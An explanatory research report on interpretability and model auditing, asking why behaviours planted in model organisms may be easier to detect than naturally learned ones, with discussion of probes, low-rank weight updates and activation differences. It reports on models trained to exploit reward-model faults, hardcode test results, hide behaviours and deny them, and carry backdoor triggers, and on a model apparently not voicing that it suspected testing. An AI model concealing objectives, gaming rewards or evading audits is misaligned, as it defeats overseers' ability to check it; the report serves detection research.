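# Why planted representations may be easier to find than naturally learned ones

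## What it means for a planted representation to be easy to find

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, using its internal numbers as well as its outputs. Anyone who proposes a new interpretability method has to show that its answers are right, but for most language models there are no known correct answers to check against. Researchers usually solve this by training a model to carry a particular fact, concept or behaviour, then checking whether the method finds it. Information that researchers deliberately put into a model this way is a planted representation. A natural representation is one that arose from ordinary training without anyone aiming for it. A model trained to show a chosen behaviour as a test case is called a model organism.

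Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such model, a version of the company's small language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers taught it that reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 exploitable faults, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited faults it had not been trained to exploit, so the team could be fairly sure that its objective was to get high scores. Knowing this let them grade an audit as right or wrong.

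A year later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used the same planted motive to test a tool that turns a model's internal state into English sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor uncovered the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% without it. Anthropic also ran the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the readings suggested that the model suspected it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers had no answer key for these suspicions, so they relied on indirect checks, such as whether the readings became less common when they made the test scenarios more realistic. They also call the auditing game a toy model, and nobody claims that the 12 to 15% carries over. Still, the score is one reason to trust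 the tool on Opus 4.6, and the strength of that reason depends on how closely a planted motive resembles whatever Opus 4.6 learned on its own.

Several groups doubt that planted representations resemble naturally learned ones. In Cloud and Slocum's *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Slocum describes planting false facts in models to build test cases for auditing. The facts stood out so much that the problem became too easy, and the models sometimes brought them up where they barely applied. Cloud and Slocum attribute this to narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data concentrated on one behaviour or topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) followed this up across 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, and could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the models' internal state on unrelated web text.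 In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that scores on planted behaviours generalise only if the planting does not make the behaviour unrealistically easy to read.

Planting a rule can damage a model, and this damage may make the rule harder to find. *Pando* (Zhong et al., 2026) plants decision-tree rules in models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, because the originals had lost some of their general ability. One tool, the logit lens, improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. This is a correlation, but it casts doubt on an argument in *Pando*. The paper concedes that planting makes the models less realistic, but argues that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles in such a favourable setting is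 unlikely to cope with a real audit. That argument holds only if planting makes rules easier to find for every tool, which is doubtful.

### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. A direction is a unit vector $u$ in the same space, and the dot product $h \cdot u$ is the value of the activation $h$ along it. Much interpretability research uses the working assumption that a concept's value can be read from the activation's value along some direction.

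A linear probe uses labels to search for that direction. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ predicts whether the concept is present. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Sparse autoencoders, which also need no labels, are networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

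Other tools produce words. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation from partway through the network, which gives a ranking of likely tokens. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor learns nothing beyond what was in the transcript. Planted secrets are useful for testing oracles because the answer is not in the text. One test in *Activation Oracles* used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The fine-tuning data for those models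 was 90% general chat, a precaution against the overly readable traces that narrow training leaves.

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Researchers run both on the same text and subtract,

$$\delta = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{base}},$$

and can then feed $\delta$ to the logit lens or to an oracle in place of the raw activation.

### Ways of planting

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that state or imply the fact or behaviour to be planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a chatbot called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Transcript distillation (TD) trains on example conversations that display the behaviour. *AuditBench* used 6,000 conversations per behaviour, half of them demonstrations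 and half ordinary chat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Those three differ in the data and the training objective. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts how the weights can change, and researchers can combine it with any of the three. It freezes the original weight matrices and adds a product of two thin matrices to each chosen one, so the change acts through at most $r$ input and output directions. AuditBench used $r = 64$ throughout.

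Researchers can also use more invasive methods. They can attach a readout head, a small extra output layer partway through the network, and train the model so that the head predicts the concept from the activations there. They can also build a network by hand, or constrain its training so tightly that only one known mechanism can do the job. Researchers can be most certain of what a hand-built network contains, but it is also the least like a model anyone would deploy.

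### Easy for which method, and with what access

How easy a representation is to find depends on the method used and its access to the model. A representation is easy to find if the method often gives the right answer with few labelled examples, few places searched, and few queries. Planted representations are easier to find than natural ones if the same method, with the same access, recovers them more often for behaviours the model shows about equally strongly.

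Behaviour strength is how often a model shows the planted behaviour when it should. A strong enough behaviour can be found without interpretability tools. In AuditBench, an AI agent that could only chat with the models reliably identified the ones that flatter their users. Szablewski and colleagues matched behaviour strength across training methods within each behaviour. They also left one group of models, trained on documents to bring up submarines in military conversations, out of their main results because an investigator could too often guess the habit from samples of the output.

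A test usually allows more access than a real audit. Whoever planted a concept can label examples of it, but an auditor may not know what to look for. *Representation biases* (2025) makes the related point that some important features may be hard to detect without knowing in advance what they are. A model organism always has a reference model, the one it was fine-tuned from, whereas Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to subtract. Access to training data also matters. In Anthropic's 2025 game, three of the four human teams found the planted motive, and the team that failed was the only one without that access.

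An auditing tool can surface relevant evidence that the investigator then fails to use. For an AuditBench model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator agents saw it but kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because the success rate in such an audit measures the tool and its user together, a claim about representations has to rest on the tool's output.

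### Four quantities

Much of the confusion about ease comes from treating four measurable things as one.

*Separation* along a direction $u$ is the distance between the averages of the two classes of labelled examples, divided by the spread within each class. A linear probe's accuracy on new examples is a practical proxy for it.

*Variance share* is how much of the total variation in the activations the concept accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure it by predicting the whole activation from the concept's value $c$ alone:

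$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(c)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h(c)$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A probe predicts the concept from the activation, and this regression runs the other way, which is why the two can disagree so badly.

*Distance from the reference* is the size of $\delta$, either measured on each text or averaged over many texts. Minder and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 samples of web text, at the first five tokens and the middle layer. A large difference vector may still decode to nothing recognisable, so Wang and colleagues scored legibility directly. They decoded 20 candidate tokens from the average difference at each position, and a judge model counted the ones relevant to the planted behaviour.

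*Search space* is the number of layers, token positions and components to be searched. In practice, researchers search very few of them. The AuditBench tools read activations at layer 40 or layer 50 of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their oracles at half depth. These settings suit a representation that is present at the chosen layer, but finding nothing there is little evidence about the other layers.

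### A concept with 0.1% of the variance

A small example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose each activation is

$$h = c\,u + \text{noise},$$

where the concept's value $c$ is $+1$ on half of the texts and $-1$ on the other half. The noise is spread over 100 directions at right angles to $u$, with a variance of 9.99 along each. The noise then contributes 999 units of variance and the concept contributes 1, or 0.1% of the total.

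Separation is perfect, because every text sits at exactly $+1$ or $-1$ along $u$. A probe fitted by least squares recovers $u$ from 101 labelled examples, provided that none of them is a combination of the others. PCA ranks $u$ last of 101 directions, and a plot of the top two components, or the top fifty, has no trace of the concept in it. (With limited data there is also a threshold of strength below which PCA recovers nothing of a direction, whatever its rank.)

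Labels alone don't make a representation easy to find, either. A cruder probe uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. With 500 examples of each class, sampling error in the 100 noisy directions is as large as the signal, and the probe classifies only about 62% of new examples correctly. It needs roughly 27,000 examples per class to reach 99%.

Reconstruction-based tools have a similar weakness. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 learn by rebuilding activations from text descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they capture 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Omitting a concept of this size from the description would lower that score by 0.001.

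Now suppose the concept was planted, and the reference model has the same noise on the same texts but lacks the concept. Subtraction cancels the noise, so $\delta$ is plus or minus $u$ on every text. The concept's share of the variance rises from 0.1% to 100%, and PCA on the differences finds it immediately. But averaging $\delta$ over all texts gives zero, because the plus and minus signs cancel. If planting had instead added $u$ to every activation regardless of content, the average would be $u$, and a labelled probe would find no difference between the classes.

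Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to compute two features through separate outputs: the value of one input, and whether the sum of four others is odd. It computed both perfectly on held-out data. Yet in the top two principal components of its last hidden layer, the activations form two clusters sorted entirely by the easier feature, the value of the single input. The odd-or-even feature appears only in later components. The researchers trained both features in on purpose, and both play the same role in the network, so deliberate training is not enough to make a representation show up in the top principal components.

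### Two comparisons that are easily confused

This report compares behaviours that someone deliberately planted in a model with those that arose without anyone intending them. Natural behaviours are harder to use in this comparison because their correct explanation isn't known in advance, though researchers can sometimes reconstruct it afterwards. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations from the autoencoder suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to malformed training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies untranslated. Researchers can check the explanation against that data, even though nobody planted the behaviour.

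A model's activations contain information it was trained to encode, but also many properties of the input that no training signal rewarded. In the network just described, a linear probe can decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training, so high probe accuracy is not evidence that training put the information there.

A representation can be heavily trained for without being planted. Ordinary training on text, for example, rewards a model for keeping track of grammar. If a probe reads a planted fact better than some arbitrary property of the input, the result may only show that training strengthens what it rewards. To isolate the effect of planting, the experiment needs to compare the planted fact with a natural behaviour that training rewarded about as much.

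### The candidate causes

Six explanations are in play for why planted representations might be easier to find, and they act on different quantities.

- Low-rank updates: if the weight change acts through only a few directions, the distance from the reference need not grow, but it lies in fewer directions, which shrinks the search space for anyone doing model diffing.
- A constant activation shift: training data that all share one subject may push every activation the same way. This raises the average distance from the reference. It leaves separation and variance untouched, since a vector added to everything distinguishes no text from any other.
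- High-variance directions made by labels: training a model to predict a label may stretch its activations along the label's direction and so raise the variance share.
- Induced linearity: a concept trained through a linear readout may end up along a single direction when it would otherwise have had a more tangled form. Separation, as a linear probe measures it, goes up.
- Localization: fine-tuning may change only some layers or components, which cuts the search space, provided the auditor looks in the right place.
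- Low interference: models appear to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so directions overlap and reading one picks up error from the others. A planted concept that gets a direction mostly to itself would have less spread within each class, and so better separation.

Measuring one quantity does not identify its cause. If the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base lie almost entirely along one direction, the cause could be a very low-rank adapter or uniform training data with no restriction on the weights. Distinguishing between them requires varying the rank while keeping the data fixed, then varying the data while keeping the rank fixed.

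## Low-rank weight updates

Low-rank updates can explain why planted representations are easy to find only if planting changes the weights in fewer directions than ordinary training does, and if that concentration helps the auditor. Both claims are less certain than they seem.

### Why narrow training pushes towards rank one

A layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. For each token, training computes an error vector $g$, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $y$. A small change $dW$ in the weights changes the loss by $g^\top dW\,x$, so the gradient for the weights is

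$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^\top.$$

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of $g$ and every row is a multiple of $x^\top$, so it has rank one. It responds only to the component of the input along $x$, and its output always lies along $g$.

Training averages this over many tokens. With $\bar g$ and $\bar x$ for the average error and the average input, the average gradient splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i x_i^\top = \bar g\,\bar x^\top + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(x_i-\bar x)^\top.$$

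The first part has rank one, while the second, the covariance of errors and inputs, can have any rank. Narrow data make the first part larger relative to the second. Documents about one false fact produce similar inputs, and the original model makes much the same mistake on all of them, so the errors also point in similar directions.

Suppose the average input and the average error each account for 10% of the squared length of a typical input or error, and the deviations from them are independent. For a single token, the part shared across tokens makes up 1% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries). Averaging over 99 tokens raises that to half, and averaging over 9,900 raises it to 99%. In a real model the errors depend on the inputs, so averaging never removes all of the covariance between them. If the data fall into several groups, each with its own typical input and error,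 the gradient has several rank-one terms. A general post-training mixture should therefore produce a higher-rank update than a corpus about one fact.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue that one component seems to dominate after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers because, by the outer-product formula, the gradient is an average of rank-one matrices. But every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, so this can't explain a low rank unless the terms also resemble each other. The algorithm they study weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward for the same question, so whatever good and bad answers have in common roughly cancels. For one component to dominate, good answers would have to differ from bad ones in a consistent way, and whether they do is an empirical question.

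The derivation also covers only one step. Once the model has learned the shared part, $\bar g$ shrinks and later steps fit what is left. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of the matrix separately, which boosts small entries and tends to spread the energy over more components. So we have good reason to expect a dominant component early in narrow training, but much less reason to expect a low-rank update at the end.

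### LoRA, and how much its limit matters

LoRA imposes a limit by construction. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write it as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers against 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. At rank 64, the setting in AuditBench, it has 524,288, or about 3%.

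If $b_k$ are the columns of $B$ and $a_k$ the rows of $A$, the adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}(a_k\cdot x)\,b_k$$

to the layer's output. Whatever the input, this sum lies in the space spanned by $b_1,\dots,b_r$. With $r=1$ it always lies on one line, and only its size and sign depend on the text. Someone who compares the two models' outputs at that layer, given the same input, could recover the line from a single token.

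In practice, training may use far fewer than $r$ directions. $B$ starts at zero, and its first gradient is $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient the full matrix would have received. If $G$ is close to $\bar g\,\bar x^\top$, the first step makes $B$ nearly rank one, even when $r$ is 64.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that stayed close to that. They studied models that draw conclusions their fine-tuning data never spell out. One model, for instance, trained on distances between "City 12345" and real cities and could then name the hidden city. The researchers put rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors the adapters added at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity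 near 1 in absolute value. The adapters had 64 directions available and used about one. (The absolute value ignores sign, so this alone doesn't show that the adapter adds the same vector everywhere, which is the constant-shift explanation.)

They then dropped the adapter and trained a single steering vector, a vector added to the activations while the model runs. It matched or beat the adapters on every task except a backdoor. An auditor who finds the direction may still be unable to interpret it, though. The logit lens gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering" for a model trained to choose safe options, but the vectors extracted from the adapters for other tasks did not appear interpretable. Steering vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with each other.

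Rank-one adapters can also produce behaviour that seems complex. In emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, tend to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses a set-up from earlier work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in which one rank-one adapter is enough to produce this effect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a likely reason. Different fine-tunes of this kind converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which has more influence on ordinary pre-training text than the narrow alternative does.

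Wang, Engels and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own tasks, the original model already represents the concept and fine-tuning only has to push activations towards it. If so, low rank measures how little the model had to change, not how complicated the behaviour is. The distinction between planted and natural representations also becomes less clear, because much of what the planted adapter activates was learned in pre-training.

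### How later layers spread the change

The limit on directions applies only to changes in the adapted matrix's own output. Suppose the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the adapter adds $(1,1)$ to its input on every text. If the input was $(2,-3)$, the output changes from $(2,0)$ to $(3,0)$, a difference of $(1,0)$. If the input was $(-3,2)$, the difference is $(0,1)$. The ReLU has turned one direction into two, and a layer with thousands of units can produce thousands. The residual stream still carries the original change forward, but later layers add their own changes to it.

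Adapters on many layers loosen the limit further. Each transformer layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one in its attention block and one in its MLP (the feed-forward block). Rank-64 adapters on both matrices in 40 layers could write directly along up to 5,120 directions, which is most of the space in a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. The rank limit therefore gives little help to an auditor reading the difference halfway through such a model, unless training used far fewer directions than the limit allowed.

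### Energy and function come apart

Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how many directions an update uses. It writes the change as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

with the singular values $\sigma_i$ in descending order, the input directions $v_i$ at right angles to each other, and the output directions $u_i$ likewise. The energy of component $i$ is $\sigma_i^2$. *Numerical rank* describes how the energy is spread. One measure is the stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, which is 1 when the first component holds all the energy and 2 when it holds half. *Functional rank* is the number of leading components needed to reproduce the behaviour when added to the original weights.

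A component's energy can differ from its effect on the output because component $i$ adds $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$, whose size depends on the input $x$ as well as on $\sigma_i$. For example, if $\sigma_1=10$ and $\sigma_2=1$, the first component has 100 times the energy of the second. But if the input has a value of 0.1 along $v_1$ and 20 along $v_2$, the first component adds a vector of length 1 and the second adds one of length 20.

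Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, measured both kinds of rank. They fully fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on classification tasks that contain shortcuts, such as judging two questions to be equivalent because they share words. In the MLP matrices they examined, 90% of the update's energy was spread across about 73 to 78% of the components. This is nearly as flat as pure noise, which would need about 79% in matrices of those proportions by the standard formula for random matrices. Yet when they kept only the top 5 to 20% of components, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the models' reliance on the shortcuts fell by 23 to 68%. Accuracy collapsed sooner when they kept the smallest components instead. Some of the preserved accuracy may come from the original model, which the truncation partly restores,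 and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

Their control experiment is more directly relevant to planting. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training data and none of the positive ones. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to rely on the marker almost completely. On a balanced test where the marker was uninformative, its accuracy was 51%, against 88% for the original model. The planted rule was very simple, yet the singular values looked nearly the same as those from the other datasets. Keeping only the top 5% of components, roughly 45 in each of the larger matrices, brought accuracy back to 87%, so those components did not carry the rule. A low-rank explanation would need the rule to be in the top one or two. This is only one small classifier, but it shows that a simple behaviour and uniform data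 don't guarantee a low-rank update without LoRA's limit on rank.

Reinforcement learning produces a different mismatch, between a component's share of the weight update's energy and its effect on reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the update has one large singular value followed by a long tail that holds nearly all the energy. Earlier work had reported that the first component alone reproduces almost the whole gain in reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this during training by discarding all but the first component of the accumulated update every ten steps. The models earned lower rewards in training but did almost as well on test problems.

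In the one-off version of this test, researchers extract the component after training and enlarge it until it has the same total energy as the full update, because at its original size it is too small to have an effect. If the component held 1% of the energy, they would multiply it by ten. The result therefore shows that the direction is sufficient when amplified, but not that it causes the effect in the trained model. The other components matter too, since extraction reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a safety benchmark from 77.4 to 73.2.

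Small changes in most of a weight matrix's singular values do not establish that the update was low-rank. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that its largest singular values grew while the rest barely changed. They conclude that new knowledge goes into a low-dimensional subspace. But they compared the complete weight matrices before and after training, and a small update spread over thousands of directions could leave those singular values almost unchanged. The singular values of $\Delta W$ itself would show whether the update was low-rank.

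For the other measurement, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models with rewards of varying strictness in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. Moving in a straight line from the weights of a leniently trained model to those of a strictly trained one smoothly reduced the number of slow programs and increased the number of incorrect ones. This trend continued some way past both ends of the line. The position along the line is a single number that controlled the behaviour, but it scaled the whole weight difference, which can have any rank.

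### Truncating the AuditBench adapters

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tries to use low rank to audit models. AuditBench models are trained to have a hidden behaviour and then trained not to confess it. In an example adapter, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the first component of each held at least half its energy. The researchers guessed that this component carried the behaviour and the weaker ones carried the training against confession. They kept only the first component of every matrix in each adapter, added the result to the original model, and asked the resulting model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. GPT-5, acting as the investigator, read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

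The investigator succeeded on 85 to 98% of the models trained on synthetic documents (SDF), but only 18 to 38% of those trained by transcript distillation (TD). The paper version, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, calls the first result a substantial improvement on earlier methods and the second near baseline.

The first result is large, but this may have more to do with the models' tendency to confess than with rank. Before any training against confession, the SDF models confessed 59% of the time and the TD models 10.5%. SDF models are trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, so they have more to confess once the suppression is removed. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found SDF models easier to audit with other tools. The SDF adapters do have lower stable ranks than the TD adapters, as the low-rank explanation predicts, but both explanations predict the same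 result here. Shrinking the whole adapter by a constant factor would be a useful control. If that produced as many confessions as truncation, the effect would not depend on which directions were removed. The paper version also introduces a decoding method that compares output probabilities without changing the weights, and reports that it performs as well.

This reading is speculative. The researchers say that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put two behaviours into separate singular components, and that they have not verified that it did. AuditBench may also be unusually favourable, because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. When they tried the adapter from Anthropic's work on hidden objectives, the first component revealed none of its 52 reward-model biases. Using two or three components revealed three biases, and with three the investigator also began to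 suspect that reward models were involved. That adapter had much higher stable ranks, which fits the idea that rank grows with the number of things a model has to learn. If so, a single planted quirk would be easier to find than a broad natural tendency.

### Searching the weight difference for backdoors

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the singular vectors to monitor a model instead of truncating it. They take the top 20 output directions of $\Delta W$ for each of the two matrices per layer that write into the residual stream. They record how closely activations on ordinary conversations align with each direction, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range. Their main test used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests.

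The method flagged at least 93% of triggered completions in eight of nine set-ups, with false positives below 1% on ordinary conversations. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words that also appeared often in the ordinary conversations, and report a much better result with different words. The method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered completions from the fully fine-tuned models, so this kind of detection did not require a low-rank restriction during training.

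The strongest component may not be the informative one. In a case study, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth singular direction of one layer's attention output matrix. An auditor who kept only the first component of each matrix would have discarded it. The monitor requires only that the useful direction be among the top 20, which is a much weaker requirement than a rank-one update.

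The method also found behaviours that nobody had planted as a test. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to three publicly released chat models and had GPT-5.1 label the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. Judging by the labels, Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to have an unusual focus on emoji. In a follow-up test, it used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. So a weight difference can also reveal natural behaviours, provided that fine-tuning introduced them.

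The method's coverage of natural behaviours was patchy. No labelled directions corresponded to political content, which made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the OLMo fine-tuning data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but three corresponded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up about 0.1%. They rightly point out that data on a subject need not change a model's behaviour, so there is no way to count how many natural behaviours the method missed. The backdoor tests have an exact score but the tests on released models don't, so comparing them can't show whether planted behaviours are easier to find.

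Full access to the weight difference does not guarantee success either, even when the difference is low-rank. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted this SVD method as a baseline for identifying backdoored LoRA checkpoints. The baseline scored 0.456, where chance is 0.5. Unlike in the method's original test, the adapters changed the query and value matrices, which do not write into the residual stream, and the task was to judge whole checkpoints without watching for triggered inputs.

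### Without the original model

All of these methods subtract the original weights. Someone who has only the fine-tuned model sees $W_0+\Delta W$, where $W_0$ has full rank and is usually much larger than $\Delta W$.

A simplified case shows how much it helps to have the original weights. Let $W_0$ be a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is about 2, and add a planted term $s\,b\,a^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors. By a standard result for random matrices, when $s$ is below 1, the top output direction of the sum has almost no relation to $b$. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between them is about $1-1/s^2$, which is 0.75 at $s=2$. Someone who has $W_0$ can subtract it and recover $b$ exactly, however small $s$ is. Finding $b$ without $W_0$ is harder still in real weight matrices, because pre-training has already given them large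 singular values that make the planted term harder to pick out.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor on five backdoored models without subtracting the original weights. With subtraction, it had caught almost every triggered prompt in all five. Without it, the monitor flagged all the triggered completions for two models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last, where it also flagged about 10% of ordinary inputs. A planted change can evidently be strong enough to detect without the original weights, but an auditor could not count on that.

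Shuttleworth and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that low-rank updates change a model's weights in a distinctive way. They define an *intruder dimension* as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that has low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original. LoRA produced them among the ten strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices, at ranks up to at least 256 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and a rank-2,048 adapter produced none in the same Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, as the low-rank explanation predicts.

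Intruders do not help an outsider much, because recognising one requires the original singular vectors for comparison. A singular vector with a large singular value could just as well come from pre-training. Intruders may also be the wrong thing to look for. Scaling them down restored much of the general language ability that the models had lost in fine-tuning, and reduced performance on the new task only a little. At least for these ordinary tasks, the most conspicuous new directions had more to do with the loss of general ability than with what the models had learned.

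The outsider can use a second model fine-tuned from the same original as a partial substitute for it, since the difference between two rank-$r$ updates has rank at most $2r$. But for a behaviour that arose in pre-training, the only earlier weights to subtract are the model's random starting weights, which leaves essentially everything the model learned. Low rank therefore makes it easier to find whatever a recent, narrow round of training added, whether or not anyone planted it. Planted behaviours in model organisms were nearly always added this way, but many natural behaviours weren't.

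### What would confirm or refute it

If low rank makes planted behaviours easier to find, the same behaviour at equal strength should become harder to find as the rank of the update rises. One could test this by training on the same data at ranks from 1 up to full fine-tuning and stopping each run when the behaviour reaches the same strength. The same auditor would then examine every model, once with the original weights and once without. Difficulty should rise with rank much more when the auditor has the original weights than when it doesn't.

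To test whether rank affects how easily an auditor can find what a model learned, researchers would have to measure the stable rank that training produced rather than rely on the LoRA setting, because a rank-64 adapter may end up using one direction. They would also have to hold everything else fixed, and perhaps add a penalty that forces the update to spread out. *An Emergent Mirage* compares a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the target modules, but the scaling constant and learning rate also change, so any difference could not be attributed to rank alone. Sun and Troitskii varied LoRA rank from 16 to 256 on one dataset, but they measured accuracy and reliance on shortcuts, not how easily an auditor could find what the model had learned.

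The explanation would fail if the auditor did equally well at every measured rank when behaviour strength was held equal. It would also be doubtful if diluting the data made the behaviour much harder to find without changing the spectrum of the update. The fully fine-tuned backdoors already rule out the strongest version of the explanation, in which planted behaviours are easy to find only because LoRA confines them to a few directions.

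## The constant activation shift left by uniform training data

Uniform training data could make planted behaviours easy to find even when nothing limits the rank of the update. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can predict all of them better by representing cake baking all the time, and training never penalises it for doing so on a text about tax law. Training would then add nearly the same vector to every activation.

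### Why training produces a shift

Suppose fine-tuning could only add a fixed vector $b$ to every activation at one layer. For a small $b$, the average loss on the planted documents changes by about

$$-g\cdot b+\frac{k}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the direction that lowers the loss fastest, averaged over all tokens, and $k$ measures how quickly the benefit runs out. The best shift is $b=g/k$. In varied documents, different tokens favour different shifts and $g$ is small. In documents on one subject they favour similar shifts, which add up. (The same average error produces the rank-one term in the gradient.)

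On unrelated text, the original model has little to gain from a constant shift, so adding one costs roughly $\frac{k'}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$. Training on the planted documents alone ignores this cost. If the training data include $m$ unrelated texts for every planted document, the best shift becomes

$$b=\frac{g}{k+mk'}.$$

With $k'=k$, one unrelated text for every ten documents shrinks the shift by only 9%, and equal amounts halve it.

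A real network can do better by representing baking only when the text is about baking. Training on narrow data doesn't reward learning this condition, because every training text meets it. Mixing in even a few unrelated texts would reward it, and so could reduce the shift by much more than the formula suggests.

*Narrow finetuning is different* describes the same problem less formally. Cloud and Slocum point out that narrow training leaves most of a model's behaviour out of the loss, and that representations may come to overrepresent whatever the training task needs, an effect they call salience. After Slocum found that his planted facts were too obvious for an auditing test, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas ran an unpublished logit lens analysis on the models. They could decode the false fact from intermediate layers even before anyone had asked a related question.

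### Reading the shift from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this observation systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents about subjects such as cake baking, Roman concrete and a drug approval. Six had learned harmful advice that made them more broadly misaligned, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

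The method, called the activation difference lens, averages the difference $\delta$ between the two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. It computes a separate average, $\bar\delta_j$, for each of the first five token positions $j$.

Averaging removes most of what depends on the individual text. The first few words of a random web page also have little to do with baking, so if the average difference decodes to baking words, that content must come from the fine-tuning.

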